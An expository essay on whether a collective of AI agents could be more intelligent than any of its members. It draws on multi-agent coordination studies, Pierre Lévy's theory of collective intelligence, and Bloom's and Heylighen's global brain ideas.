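# Whether a Collective of AI Systems Could Be More Intelligent Than Any of Its Members

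## The question and the terms it needs

A group has collective intelligence if, by working together, its members can solve problems better than they would separately. The philosopher Pierre Lévy, the writer Howard Bloom and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen each argued that many minds in a network can think in ways that no single mind can, and the members of such a network can now be AI systems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents, all running the same Anthropic model, that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the other 999, and the job took 28.7 hours. The question is whether anything in that team was intelligent besides the individual agents.

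The proof alone can't settle whether a collective of AI systems could be more intelligent than any of its members. A thousand bricklayers can build a wall that none of them could finish alone in a year, but nobody thinks this makes the crew more intelligent than each bricklayer. It also helps to know what the members of an AI collective are and how they are connected.

### What an agent is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. These words and fragments are called tokens, and an English token averages about three quarters of a word. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on billions of stored numbers called parameters. Developers adjust these during training, first by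 having the model predict huge amounts of existing text and then by rewarding answers and actions that turn out well.

Two runs of the same model use identical parameters, so any difference between them comes from the text each one is given or from chance in how tokens are picked. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Generating each token takes computing time, so researchers who compare systems often fix a token budget, the amount of text that a model or a group may generate on a task.

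An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that takes a series of actions towards a task. A model that only answers questions isn't yet an agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent starts with a history *h*₀ that contains only the task. At step *t* the model processes the history and selects an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ), where π is the rule that maps histories to actions. An action is a call to a tool, such as a web search. The environment returns an observation, *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ). The software adds the action and observation to the history, so that *h*ₜ₊₁ is *h*ₜ followed by (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), and the loop repeats. In the paper's example, the agent searches for the word "pandas", gets back the line "Found 5 files", and chooses its next call with that line in the history. When the history becomes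 too long for the model to take in, the software shortens it.

This way of describing agents also determines how to count them. If a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, Kim and colleagues still count one agent, because everything happens in a single loop with a single history. The same model running in two loops with two histories counts as two agents. By that count, the Fermat team had 1,000 members, all running on one model. A new human colleague brings a new brain, but a new agent may add only another loop and history, so there is reason to doubt from the start that a thousand agents hold anything like a thousand points of view.

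### Ways of joining agents

A set of agents is a collective when their outputs affect one another or are combined into a joint result. In the loosest arrangement, the agents don't know about each other. Each attempts the task separately, and a final step pools the answers, for instance by majority vote, which takes the answer that most attempts give. To see what parallel work achieves without any checking, Kim and colleagues tested an even simpler "independent" system, whose last step joins the outputs without comparing them.

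A lead agent with helpers is the arrangement most like an office. The lead divides the task, assigns the pieces and reviews the results, and may repeat this for several rounds. The helpers communicate only with the lead. The lead can catch their mistakes before they reach the final answer, but it is also a bottleneck, since all the findings must pass through its history.

Free discussion has no lead. Every agent receives every other agent's messages, and they debate for some number of rounds, ideally until they agree. If *n* agents each take up to *k* steps in each of *d* rounds, the model runs on the order of *d* × *n* × *k* times, compared with *k* for a single agent. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Some systems combine a lead with limited direct talk between helpers. Kim and colleagues measured coordination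 overhead relative to a single agent on the same tasks. It was 58% for the independent system, 263% for discussion, 285% for a lead with helpers, and 515% for the combination.

Part of that overhead is unavoidable. A single agent has everything it has done in one history, until the software starts cutting that history, but the members of a group have to compress what they find into messages, which loses detail.

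Agents can also skip most of the messages and work on a shared record. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work in parallel on one body of code. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, and for about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run) that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent could build on what the others had written. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment stigmergy, as when ants follow trails left by other ants. In principle, a shared record also scales better than discussion, because a thousand agents need only a thousand connections to the record, rather than half a million to each other. Real teams mix these methods. The Fermat team had a lead, but its agents also used a common database to claim tasks, leave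 notes and log finished work.

### Intelligence and emergence

People disagree about how to define intelligence, but for this report it is enough to call a system intelligent to the degree that it succeeds across many kinds of task. Kim and colleagues rank their models in a similar way, using an index that combines scores on tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Because the definition depends only on what a system accomplishes, it can be applied to a person, a program, an ant colony or a team.

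The most important words in this definition are "many kinds". A pocket calculator is better than every human at long division but isn't intelligent. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is far more impressive, but a team that proved it would still have to do well at quite different things to count as intelligent in this sense. A system could also succeed at everything and understand nothing, which seems a fair objection to using the word this way. But the objection applies equally to single agents and groups, so it doesn't help us compare them.

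"Emergent" causes more trouble, because people often use it as if it explained something. A property of a whole is emergent when no member has it alone and it arises from how the members interact. In a traffic jam on a busy motorway, for example, one driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes harder, and some way back the cars stop. The jam then moves backwards along the road, although every driver in it is trying to go forwards, and it may last long after the car that started it has left. The cars also have a total weight that no single car has, but this isn't emergent because it is just the sum of their individual weights. Spacing the cars a kilometre apart would remove the jam without changing their total weight.

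The traffic jam could be simulated from the drivers' speeds, gaps and reaction times alone, so an emergent property need not be mysterious. It need not be useful either, since the jam delays drivers. Some group effects are useful without being emergent. If pooling separate answers gives a better result than a single answer, the gain is real even though the agents never interacted.

This matters when the word is used to describe AI systems. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), for example, describes groups of research agents with no central lead and lists "emergent collective coordination" among the things that replace one. The phrase is clear enough as a description of what designers want, but measurement is needed to establish whether the coordination appears and whether it helps.

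### Three claims in one question

The question "Could a collective of AI systems be more intelligent than its members?" contains at least three claims, and a person could sensibly accept any of them and reject the others.

The most familiar claim is that a group can be more capable than any of its members. The obvious test is to give the group and its best member the same tasks and compare the results, accounting for how much computing each can use.

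A separate claim is that a group can organise itself without anyone telling it how. A group can be capable without doing this. An orchestra does more than any violinist can, but it plays from a printed score under a conductor. Self-organisation also doesn't always help the group, since nobody arranges the traffic jam and it leaves everyone worse off. Testing for self-organisation requires comparing the instructions a group received with the structure it ended up with. The Fermat team falls somewhere between the orchestra and the traffic jam. Its developers assigned the roles of lead and helper, and told the lead to split up the problem and hand out the parts. Martin reports that the agents got no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

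The claim about goals is that a group can pursue a goal that no member has, which is easy to confuse with producing an outcome that no member wanted. In a bank run, each depositor tries to withdraw their own savings, and together they ruin the bank, but it would be strange to say that the crowd was aiming at bankruptcy. It becomes more reasonable to say that a group has its own goal if it keeps finding new routes to the same end when something gets in the way, and none of its members is pursuing that end. Skill is poor evidence that a group has its own goal. The Fermat team was very capable, but it pursued the goal its developers had given it.

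None of the three claims requires the group to be conscious. Each test concerns what the group does, and a group could pass them all without experiencing anything. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer made a similar distinction. According to Heylighen's history of the global brain idea, *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Spencer called society an organism and in the same work denied that it had a mind of its own. He thought that consciousness sits in a small part of an animal's body, whereas in a society it is "diffused throughout the aggregate", meaning that the individual people have it.

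### From the ant colony to the global brain

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler went further than Spencer's analogy in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a lecture he gave to biologists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in August 1910. He argued that an ant colony is an organism and doesn't merely resemble one. By an organism he meant a coordinated system of activities directed at feeding itself, producing others of its kind and protecting itself and its offspring. A colony does all this as a unit, and it also repairs itself. If a young colony loses its workers, a well-nourished queen will rear new ones, and if a colony loses its queen, a worker will often begin to lay eggs. The repair sometimes fails, as when the larvae of one beetle eat so much of the brood in a nest that the ants try to turn their remaining queen larvae into workers, but start too late and produce useless creatures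 halfway between the two. These reactions are close to the evidence needed for the claim about goals, since it is hard to believe that a single ant has a view on how many workers the colony should have. However, natural selection had millions of years to shape them, and a newly assembled team of AI agents has no such history. The queen lays eggs but doesn't govern the colony, and no other ant does either. Wheeler rejected explanations that relied on a "spirit of the hive" or on entelechy, the non-material controlling principle proposed by the embryologist Hans Driesch, which he thought belonged in metaphysics. He left open the question of what does regulate the colony.

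Others applied the idea to the whole planet. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Teilhard de Chardin (1923), in *Hominization*, described a "noosphere", a sphere of conscious thought that humans had added to the living world. By 1947, in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he was presenting it as a biological reading of human history, in which economic and mental ties draw people together until they can hardly think except collectively. He expected the process to end in a kind of super-consciousness, so his version, unlike Wheeler's, requires the group to be conscious, and it is the hardest to test. The novelist Wells (1938), in *World Brain*, had a more practical scheme: a permanent world encyclopaedia, open to everybody, which a large staff would keep indexing and revising, and which he hoped would lead to world peace. Despite its name, it was closer to a public institution than to an organism,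 and people would have had to plan and run it. The phrase "global brain" came from the British physicist Peter Russell in 1982, who combined Teilhard's vision with systems theory and recommended meditation as a way to deepen the links between people. Russell also argued, as the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later did, that a new level of organisation might be due because a brain has about ten billion neurons and the world would soon have about ten billion people. Heylighen answers that the brain has more like 100 billion neurons, and that the argument was only ever a coarse analogy, because similar numbers don't explain how or why a new level of organisation would form.

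## Lévy's theory of collective intelligence

Pierre Lévy published *L'intelligence collective* in 1994. He had studied history in Paris, where he attended the philosopher Michel Serres's courses for almost 15 years, and in the late 1980s he worked on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. People called these programs artificial intelligence, but Lévy told Peters (2015), in *Interview with Pierre A. Lévy, French philosopher of collective intelligence*, that he came to see them as a powerful medium for sharing human knowledge. He has kept that view through several later kinds of AI, and it explains most of what he now says about language models.

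### The definition, clause by clause

Lévy defines collective intelligence as a form of intelligence that is "universally distributed", "constantly enhanced" and "coordinated in real time", and that results in "the effective mobilization of skills". This wording comes from the English translation, which the physicist Nielsen quotes in *“Collective Intelligence”, by Pierre Levy*. Lévy means more by the term than a group's ability to outperform its members, and a group can meet some parts of his definition without meeting all of them.

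Lévy holds that collective intelligence is universally distributed because nobody knows everything, everybody knows something, and humanity as a whole holds all the knowledge there is. The claim that nobody knows everything is hard to dispute, and Lévy still relies on it in *Collective Intelligence and AI* (2026), where he writes that no individual has more than a tiny fraction of the knowledge and skills that sustain the modern world. The claim that everybody knows something matters more to his theory, because it means that every member has something to contribute. For example, a hospital cleaner knows things about the hospital that its director doesn't.

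The French word behind "enhanced" in "constantly enhanced" is *valorisée*, as Meunier quotes it in *Recension*, a review of the book. It is closer to "valued" than to "made more intelligent", and this sense better fits Lévy's own explanation. In a passage that the website organism.earth reproduces in *All quotes from Pierre Lévy’s*, he writes that nobody enhances an intelligence by ridiculing it, ignoring it or leaving it unused, and he counts school reports, corporate job profiles and unemployment among the ways societies waste ability. The clause is therefore partly moral, and a company that humiliated its employees would not satisfy it even if they produced brilliant results.

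Lévy's theory relies on computers for coordination in real time. A printed encyclopaedia also pools knowledge, but a reader who finds a mistake in it has to wait for the next edition to see it corrected. Lévy wanted people who live far apart to work within a shared, changing picture of what they know, so that each could respond to the others' contributions as they arrived.

Under the clause about skills, a group has to identify its members' skills before it can mobilise them, and to identify them it must recognise skills of very different kinds. A group that had a complete inventory of skills but never used it would fail at the last step, mobilisation.

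The goal of all four clauses is for members to recognise and enrich one another. The definition doesn't require the group to outperform its best member at anything. A village might satisfy every clause and still play worse chess than its one grandmaster. Evidence that a group is intelligent in Lévy's sense therefore doesn't show that it is more capable than each of its members.

### Four spaces and an improvised choir

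Lévy placed the idea in a history of humanity, which he divided into four "anthropological spaces", worlds of meaning that people create through their languages, tools and institutions and then live inside. The Earth took shape with the languages and techniques of the Palaeolithic, and a person there is above all somebody's relative. The Territory began when people settled, and it brought the state, writing and the division of labour. A person became the owner of a field or the subject of a king. In the space of commodities, which triumphed with capitalism, people identify themselves by their jobs and their wealth. In the knowledge space, they would identify themselves by what they know. A new space doesn't abolish the old ones, so someone can have a family, a passport and a salary at once.

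In Meunier's account of the scheme, signs change from space to space along with identities. On the Earth, words share in the things they name. In the Territory, the state and its scribes come between words and things. In the space of commodities, the press and television circulate signs that refer mainly to other media. In the knowledge space, signs would reconnect with what people are doing. Lévy admitted that the knowledge space did not exist yet. He thought new technology made it possible, but that governments, companies and citizens would still have to choose it.

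Murray, in a review that shares the book's title, *Collective Intelligence*, finds the scheme a little fanciful and complains that it contains "no struggles, trials or climactic transformations". This is a real gap, because predicting a move from one space to the next requires knowing what drives people out of the old one, and describing each space doesn't explain that.

Lévy also asked when a group of people can fairly say "we", and sorted groups into three ideal types. Families, clans and tribes are organic groups. States, churches, large companies and revolutionary masses are "molar" groups, held together by something above or outside their members, such as a god, a myth or a representative. "Molecular" groups organise themselves, and their members stay distinct. Lévy took the terms "molar" and "molecular" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whom he names among his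 biggest influences. His model for the molecular group is a choir improvising in several parts, where each singer must listen to the others, sing something different and stay in harmony. He thought electronic tools would let thousands of citizens do something similar by showing them a constantly changing picture of their debates. He scorned the idea that such a tool should make the decisions itself.

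An anthill is a poor model for a collectively intelligent group, even when the colony does well. Belonging to a colony doesn't give an ant a wider view of the world, and workers are usually interchangeable. Lévy rejects the idea that individual minds should merge into an "indistinguishable magma". In *Symbolism, Digital Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes both people and ants as coordinating through stigmergy. But animal signals are few and inherited, refer only to the present situation, and can't express arguments. People leave texts, which others can answer, reinterpret and combine centuries later.

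Murray nevertheless groups Lévy with the American writer Kevin Kelly, as someone who wants people to give up individualism and embrace the hive mind. This reverses Lévy's view of the individual, though the comparison has some basis, since Lévy himself has listed Kelly's hive mind and Teilhard's noosphere among the ideas related to his own.

### The knowledge trees

Lévy and Michel Authier published a book on "knowledge trees" in 1992. Lévy had recently served on a French government think tank on educational reform. The think tank proposed an open map of knowledge that would grow out of the paths people had actually taken in learning, but the government rejected it. Lévy also credited a French movement of exchange networks, in which people teach one another what they know.

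Schools usually start from a list of prerequisites. Somebody decides in advance that algebra comes before statistics, and a pupil who has missed a step can't go on. A knowledge tree works the other way round:

1. The members of a community, such as a company or a neighbourhood, contribute what they know and the paths by which they learned it, including skills that schools don't rate highly.
2. Software combines these paths into a single picture of the community's skills, in the form of a tree.
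3. Each member finds her own place in the tree, sees who knows things that she doesn't, and gets in touch with them.
4. When she learns something new her path changes, so the tree changes too, and the next person to look at it sees a different picture.

Suppose a retired electrician on a housing estate adds wiring to the tree and a teenager there adds video editing. A neighbour who wants to install a camera can find both of them. She might also notice that several people who learned wiring had started by repairing bicycles, a route no syllabus would have suggested. If she takes the same route, her path becomes evidence for later learners. The tree gives her a way into new knowledge and public recognition for what she already knew. It also lets the community regulate itself without a manager, because everybody can see which skills are plentiful and which are missing.

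In 1994 Lévy wrote that the trees were being used in companies, schools, universities and neighbourhoods. This shows that people were willing to try them, but not that the trees worked. A proper test would set two similar communities the same problems and give only one of them a tree. The trees also rely on what people report about themselves, and people are often wrong about what they know.

The "cosmopedia" applied the same principle on a larger scale. It was an online encyclopaedia connected by hypertext links, and *The Philosophical Concept of Algorithmic Intelligence* (Lévy, 2014) presents it as an anticipation of Wikipedia. Unlike Wells's world encyclopaedia, it had no large staff. According to the reader's notes in AardRock Wiki's *Collective Intelligence*, "cosmopedia" was another name for the knowledge space, so it would hold the knowledge of the same people who consulted it.

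### From the active intellect to IEML

Lévy formed the theory in 1993 while reading the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. Muslim, Jewish and Christian thinkers in the tradition of Aristotle had described an "active intellect", a mind separate from any body that passes intelligible forms down from God to humanity. Each person receives only a small part of them. Lévy kept the idea that all human knowledge has a living unity, but he thought this unity would come up from the many people who hold the knowledge rather than down from God. Computers would give them a place to combine what they know.

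He later called this meeting place the algorithmic medium. Printing and broadcasting copy symbols automatically, whereas software can also transform them. Lévy told Peters that clicking "like" on Facebook is already a simple form of writing in the new medium, because it gives orders to the algorithms that choose what the user sees next.

By 2014 Lévy wanted the medium to serve as a mirror in which collective intelligence could observe its own thinking, much as dancers perfect their movements by watching themselves. He argued that only then would it reach its next stage, which he called reflexive collective intelligence. He warned against taking this for a group mind: "Collective intelligence does not and will not have autonomous consciousness". The awareness would belong to individual people, who would better understand the collective they take part in.

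A mirror of this kind needs a way to compare meanings. In *artificial intelligence at the service of collective intelligence* (2023), Lévy complains that there are hundreds of incompatible systems for classifying data, such as one for museums and another for websites. His remedy is IEML, the Information Economy MetaLanguage, an artificial language that took some thirty years of work. The form of an IEML expression determines its meaning, so a program can calculate how two expressions are related, which it could not do from the spelling of English words like "doctor" and "nurse". In *IEML* (2022), Lévy claims that the language can express as much as a natural language with a syntax simple enough for exact computation.

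IEML starts from six primitives: void, virtual, actual, sign, being and thing. Lévy gives it a dictionary of 3,000 concepts, which the grammar can combine into an unlimited number of sentences. Software reconstructs the network of grammatical and conceptual relations in an IEML text, translates that network into natural languages, and calculates how the text relates to others. If two museums in different countries labelled similar bowls with unrelated words, IEML would let a computer match the bowls.

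Lévy said that nobody in the scientific community expected the programme to work, and that scholars he admired, including Umberto Eco and Claude Lévi-Strauss, had said language could not be mathematised. He answered that he had done it and that his published grammar proved it. The grammar may well prove that someone can build a formal language with computable relations between its expressions, but not that those relations match what people mean, which depends on somebody translating their meanings into IEML accurately. VICE's *How the Internet's Collective Human Intelligence Could Outsmart AI* reported that Lévy had done the mathematics but still had to get the software written. The education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal "super-interesting but also super-difficult".

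Language models could take over the project's translation work, and in *Towards Reasonable Agents* (2023) Lévy sketched an "IEML_GPT" along with a network of knowledge bases that communities would categorise in IEML. But the models' success has also hurt the project. Lévy had argued in 2014 that a science of intelligence needed a complete model of meaning and couldn't rest on statistical correlations between texts, yet models that learned from such correlations now translate and classify very well without any metalanguage. He replies that neural networks make many kinds of errors and can't justify their results, while a symbolic model makes its concepts and their relations explicit. This would be an advantage for a group that wants to inspect its own thinking, although he admits that experts build such models slowly and at great cost.

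### Generative AI and consciousness

In 2015 Lévy called collective intelligence "the opposite of artificial intelligence", because it aims to make people smarter with computers instead of making computers smarter than people. He has since brought the two closer together, writing in 2023 that generative AI is far from autonomous and extends the collective intelligence that produced its data. His example was the image generator Midjourney, which had more than a million users on its servers, where they exchanged prompts and learned from one another. In *Learning in collective intelligence with artificial intelligence* (2026) he describes a language model as a "statistical compression" of digital memory, which connects accumulated human knowledge with people thinking now.

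Lévy points out that people who publish a text or question a model may help to train later models, and so indirectly help to answer other people's questions. In a classroom, he would let an AI rephrase pupils' ideas, propose interim summaries or argue the opposite case, and have the pupils criticise and improve what it wrote. He doesn't want the AI to replace discussion among the pupils.

His view that AI can't outgrow this role is harder to accept. In *Human Intelligence, the Secret of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he calls the autonomous AI that "surpasses" human intelligence a fiction. He argues that people write the training texts, build the data centres and design the algorithms, and that human readers supply the meaning of the output. But all of this could be true of a system that outperformed every one of those people, because where a skill comes from doesn't limit how far it can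 develop. Lévy's own theory makes this hard to deny, since it holds that human beings also get their languages, their tools and almost all their knowledge from others, and nobody concludes from this that a mathematician can't surpass her teachers.

He has been more tentative about consciousness, and not entirely consistent. In *A meditation on consciousness* (2025), he considers the hypothesis that every self-organising system has some inner existence, in proportion to its complexity. If so, language models may have an abstract kind of reflexivity, but he argues that they would still lack pleasure, pain and sensation because they have no bodies. They would also lack intentionality, the directedness of a mind towards objects. The essay also describes AI as a contemporary version of the active intellect, because it gives individuals access to humanity's accumulated memory. Four months later,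 in the essay on the secret of AI, he denies without qualification that AI has consciousness.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Condition*, Lévy (2026) proposes the term "artificial person" for a model made individual by one user's documents, instructions and past conversations. It says "I", people address it as "you", and it remembers them, but he calls it "singular without being autonomous". He very much doubts that it has an inner life or a will, but he suspends judgement because nobody can observe whether there is a consciousness behind the replies. The artificial person draws on a "collective person", made up of the world's digital memory, the human population and its technical surroundings, which together exceed what any individual can grasp.

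It isn't clear whether this larger person has goals. In 2023 Lévy argued that an intelligent entity needs a self with its own goals, because an entity without goals has no obstacles to overcome. He said that such an entity can be a society or an ecosystem. In the same essay he described collective consciousness as a horizon that humanity has not reached. These remarks are compatible with his 2014 denial, because a society might pursue goals without experiencing anything. But he gives no method for telling a society's own goals from those of its members, so his theory can't be used to determine whether a collective has goals that its members don't.

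### A description, a forecast or a programme

Lévy mixes statements of fact, predictions and proposals, often within a few lines, and different evidence counts against each.

Lévy's main factual claim is that knowledge is spread across people and that groups think better when they use it. His best example is science. In an essay with the same title as his book, *Collective Intelligence*, he describes scientists as the first community to organise itself explicitly in this way, since each member has to know what the others have found, add something original and help them do the same. If groups that could see and draw on all their members' skills regularly did no better than groups that couldn't, Lévy would be wrong about what makes a group intelligent.

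His forecasts have a mixed record. In 1994, when less than one per cent of humanity was online, he expected the internet to become the main medium of communication, and by 2023 more than two thirds were online. There is no sign of the single worldwide democracy that he foretold in the essay, with laws that would end war. He also predicted in the book that the economy would centre on what nobody can fully automate, above all the making of social bonds. Nielsen wasn't convinced, because other things remain scarce too. Better evidence against the prediction comes from Lévy's own report in 2025 that millions of people had become addicted to talking with a machine that serves them as friend, confidant or psychotherapist. If he replied that a bond with a machine isn't a social bond, he would make the forecast true by definition.

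Lévy would probably object to this kind of scoring. He calls his method "poetic imagination" and contrasts it with scientific prediction. He says he is more interested in what path an interpretation opens up than in whether it is true. This is reasonable for a reformer, since a proposal isn't refuted by the fact that nobody has carried it out yet. It is less reasonable as a defence of claims about where the world is heading. When he writes about war, Lévy declines to list the obstacles to peace and asks his readers to treat their reasons for doubt as illusions. No event could count against a theory defended this way, so it can't be used to estimate how likely peace is.

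Meunier finds the vision too clear and too euphoric, and thinks Lévy leaves many possible bad effects of the knowledge space unexplored. But he thinks it would be a mistake to stop at that criticism, because the book is a utopia, not an impact study. He thinks the right test is whether the devices the project inspires can bring it about. So far the results are modest. Some organisations adopted the trees, but in 2014 Lévy conceded that the world was still far from the ideal. He counts Wikipedia, open-source software and open-access journals as steps towards it, but by Meunier's test they support Lévy's project only if Lévy's ideas helped produce them, and resemblance alone doesn't show that.

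Lévy has responded more than once to the charge that he is too cheerful. He says he picks out hopeful signs to make the paths to freedom vivid, and has never claimed that all is well. In *Are social networks and AI responsible for our misfortunes?* (2025), he writes that journalists, politicians and teachers have been denouncing computing for more than thirty years, and that adding his own "lamentations" would do little good. His recent essays are also darker than the book. He worries that models will increasingly train on text written by other models, and that AI will encourage endless repetition and herd thinking.

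These replies deal mostly with his tone. Meunier has a more specific doubt, that shared thinking might produce as much competition between individuals as cooperation. Scientists, who belong to Lévy's own model community, cooperate but also race each other to publish. Lévy leaves room for competition, mainly as a harmless outlet for aggression or as a contest to find the best ways of cooperating, whereas Howard Bloom makes it part of how a group thinks.

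## The global brain according to Bloom and Heylighen

Howard Bloom argues that a group thinks by letting its members try different things and then backing the ones that succeed. *Beyond the Supercomputer* (Bloom, 1998) applies this theory to bacterial colonies, teenage gangs and nation states, and calls them all learning machines. His later book *Global Brain* is based on the same theory. Heylighen's global brain is a network of people and computers that learns by changing the links between them. Both propose a mechanism, which makes their claims easier to check than Lévy's.

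### Bloom's five elements

*Conformity enforcers* make the members of a group similar enough to work together. *Diversity generators* make them different enough that somebody may already have an answer when conditions change, so each individual is "a hypothesis in the group mind". *Inner judges*, which Bloom called "utility sorters" in 1998, rate how useful each member is, often from inside the member's own body. *Resource shifters* move food, influence and company towards the members who rate well and away from the rest. *Intergroup tournaments* are contests between whole groups that force each group to keep inventing.

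In *Conformity, Diversity, and the Global Brain*, a review of the book, Wampler treats the first two elements as kinds of people, such as the playground bully who punishes anyone odd. But Bloom also counts genes and hormones among the elements, so they are better understood as jobs, and one person might do several.

Bloom's most detailed example is a colony of *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that the physicist Eshel Ben-Jacob studied for five years at Tel Aviv University.

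1. The conformity enforcer is the genome. Because all the cells carry much the same genes, they can produce and respond to the same chemical signals.
2. Signals from neighbouring cells switch genes on and off, which generates diversity among cells with identical DNA. While food is plentiful, some cells eat it and others live on the waste, which would otherwise poison the colony. When food runs short, the cells release a repellent, and about 10,000 groups of them spread outwards.
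3. Each of these groups has an inner judge, a chemical response to what it finds. A group that reaches food releases an attractant, and one that finds nothing releases a repellent.
4. Resources shift as a result. Cells gather where the food is, while the unsuccessful groups starve alone. Bloom compares this to the line in Mark's gospel about giving more to those who already have.
5. For the tournament, Bloom had to use his imagination, because Ben-Jacob grew each colony alone in its dish. He supposes that a spore of another species lands there and can eat what *B. subtilis* can't. The newcomer would multiply while the old colony hurried to adapt.

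The fifth element is therefore speculation in this example, although Bloom's account of evolution depends on it heavily.

Bloom identifies despair as the inner judge in humans. *Biology, Evolution and the Global Brain* describes experiments on "learned helplessness" in which two rats in neighbouring cages received the same electric shocks. One rat had a switch that stopped the current in both cages, and it stayed active and healthy. The other eventually lay down and accepted the shocks. Its immune system weakened, and it failed to escape when the experimenters provided a way out. Since the shocks were identical, lack of control must have caused the harm. The experiments are good evidence that failure can affect an animal's body, but weaker evidence that this effect exists to inform a group, because the helpless rat had no group.

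### The loop in numbers

The inner judges and resource shifters form a loop, which is easier to follow with numbers. These are an illustration and not Bloom's. Suppose a group uses three strategies in equal shares, and they pay 1, 2 and 3. After each round, every strategy's share changes in proportion to what it earned:

new share = old share × payoff ÷ average payoff

| | Pays 1 | Pays 2 | Pays 3 | Average payoff |
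|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.00 |
| After 1 round | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.33 |
| After 2 rounds | 1/14 | 4/14 | 9/14 | 2.57 |
| After 10 rounds | under 0.01% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 2.98 |

The group has learned which of the three strategies is best, although no member compared them. Each member needs to know only its own result, as long as members with good results attract more followers.

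Honeybees do something similar when a swarm looks for a new nest. A scout visits a site, returns, and performs a "waggle dance" that gives its location, dancing longer for a better site. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which other bees go to whichever site they first see advertised, without knowing how good it is or whether another bee is dancing for a better one. Bees are more likely to come across a longer dance, so good sites still gain visitors. For a large swarm whose members mix freely, the expected change in each site's share of the bees follows the formula above.

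Soma and colleagues prove that such a swarm learns exactly as one reinforcement learning agent would, meaning a program that learns by trial and error. Imagine the agent in front of a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps a probability of choosing each machine, pulls one, and makes that machine more likely in proportion to the reward. In the swarm, the share of bees committed to a site takes the place of the probability, and each bee's visit counts as one pull. If a bee gets reward *r* from a site whose current share is *π*, her dance raises that share by

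(1/*N*) × (*r*/*v*) × (1 − *π*)

where *N* is the number of bees and *v* is the average reward. The other shares shrink to make room. With more bees each visit matters less, so one lucky visit is less likely to mislead a big swarm than a small one.

Bloom's idea holds in the model, where a group of blind imitators can learn even though none of its members learns anything. But the average payoff in the table climbs towards 3 and never passes it, and a third of the members already had a payoff of 3 at the start. Bloom wrote that a group's powers "transcend those of the individuals within it". The loop alone is useful because it brings everyone up to the level of the best members, but it doesn't take the group beyond that level.

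### What happens when an element is missing

Without diversity, the loop has no alternatives to select from. If nobody starts with the strategy that has a payoff of 3, its share is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any payoff. The group settles on the strategy with a payoff of 2 and never discovers the better one.

Success can also reduce diversity. After ten rounds, fewer than one member in 60,000 still uses the worst strategy, so a group of 1,000 would probably have lost it altogether. If conditions then changed and that strategy became the best, no member would be using it for others to copy. If a tenth of the members instead choose at random in every round, the average payoff settles at only about 2.8, because some members are always using worse strategies. But if the payoffs reverse, most of the group is using the new best strategy within four rounds.

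*The Huddle and the Squabble*, part of Bloom's history of the global brain in the magazine Telepolis, describes how early humans spread across nearly ten thousand miles yet kept making much the same stone tools for about two million years. Bloom attributes this to conformity. Smaller brains or thinly scattered populations could have had the same effect, so the example is suggestive at best.

Without resource shifting, the shares stay at a third each and the average payoff stays at 2, even if every member knows precisely how well it is doing. A company would be in this position if it measured every team's results but gave each team the same budget as last year. Shifting resources based on the wrong signal can do more harm than not shifting them, because a group that rewards confidence will fill up with confident people.

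Bloom never specifies how much conformity a group needs. He prefers Athens, his model of diversity, to Sparta, his model of conformity, even though Sparta won their war. Wampler objects that the names of the elements already favour diversity, and that Bloom neglects successful societies, such as Japan, that put more weight on the collective. She also finds it odd to define five elements that work together and then ask people to choose one of them. She has a point, because unless the theory specifies the right balance in advance, almost any success or failure can be explained by too much of one element or the other. In the example above, the best amount of random choice depends on how often the payoffs change, which one could measure.

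### The quarrel over group selection

Bloom's inner judges are hard to square with natural selection, because an animal that responds to failure by getting sick or driving away its companions seems to help its rivals. Bloom's answer is group selection, the idea that traits can spread because they help whole groups survive, even if they harm the individuals that carry them.

The standard objection to this is that a gene leaves fewer copies of itself if it makes its carrier give up food or mates for the good of the group. Such a gene becomes rarer in each generation, however much the group benefits. Even in a group made up entirely of altruists, one selfish newcomer would receive everyone's help and outbreed them.

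The biologist William Hamilton explained in the 1960s how altruism could survive anyway. A gene for helping can spread if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the helper and the recipient are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and *c* is the number the helper loses. Bloom says later studies of real bee colonies refuted Hamilton because they found much more genetic variety than his mathematics allowed. But the rule doesn't require the bees to be near-clones. Workers with the same mother and different fathers have an *r* of about a quarter, so a gene for helping can still spread among them if the recipient gains more than four times as many offspring as the helper loses. Extra variety makes the condition harder to meet, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

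Bloom's other argument draws on illness and defeat. He says isolated people and animals are the most likely to become depressed and die, though they have the fewest relatives who could benefit. Hamilton's theory would struggle to explain this if the decline had evolved to help others, but it may not have evolved to help anybody. A response that is useful in small doses can do harm when it goes on too long, and illness can cause isolation as well as follow from it. Bloom (2015), in *The Biological Tricks That Knit A Global Brain*, even counts freezing in front of a predator as potentially suicidal, although an animal that keeps still is often harder to see.

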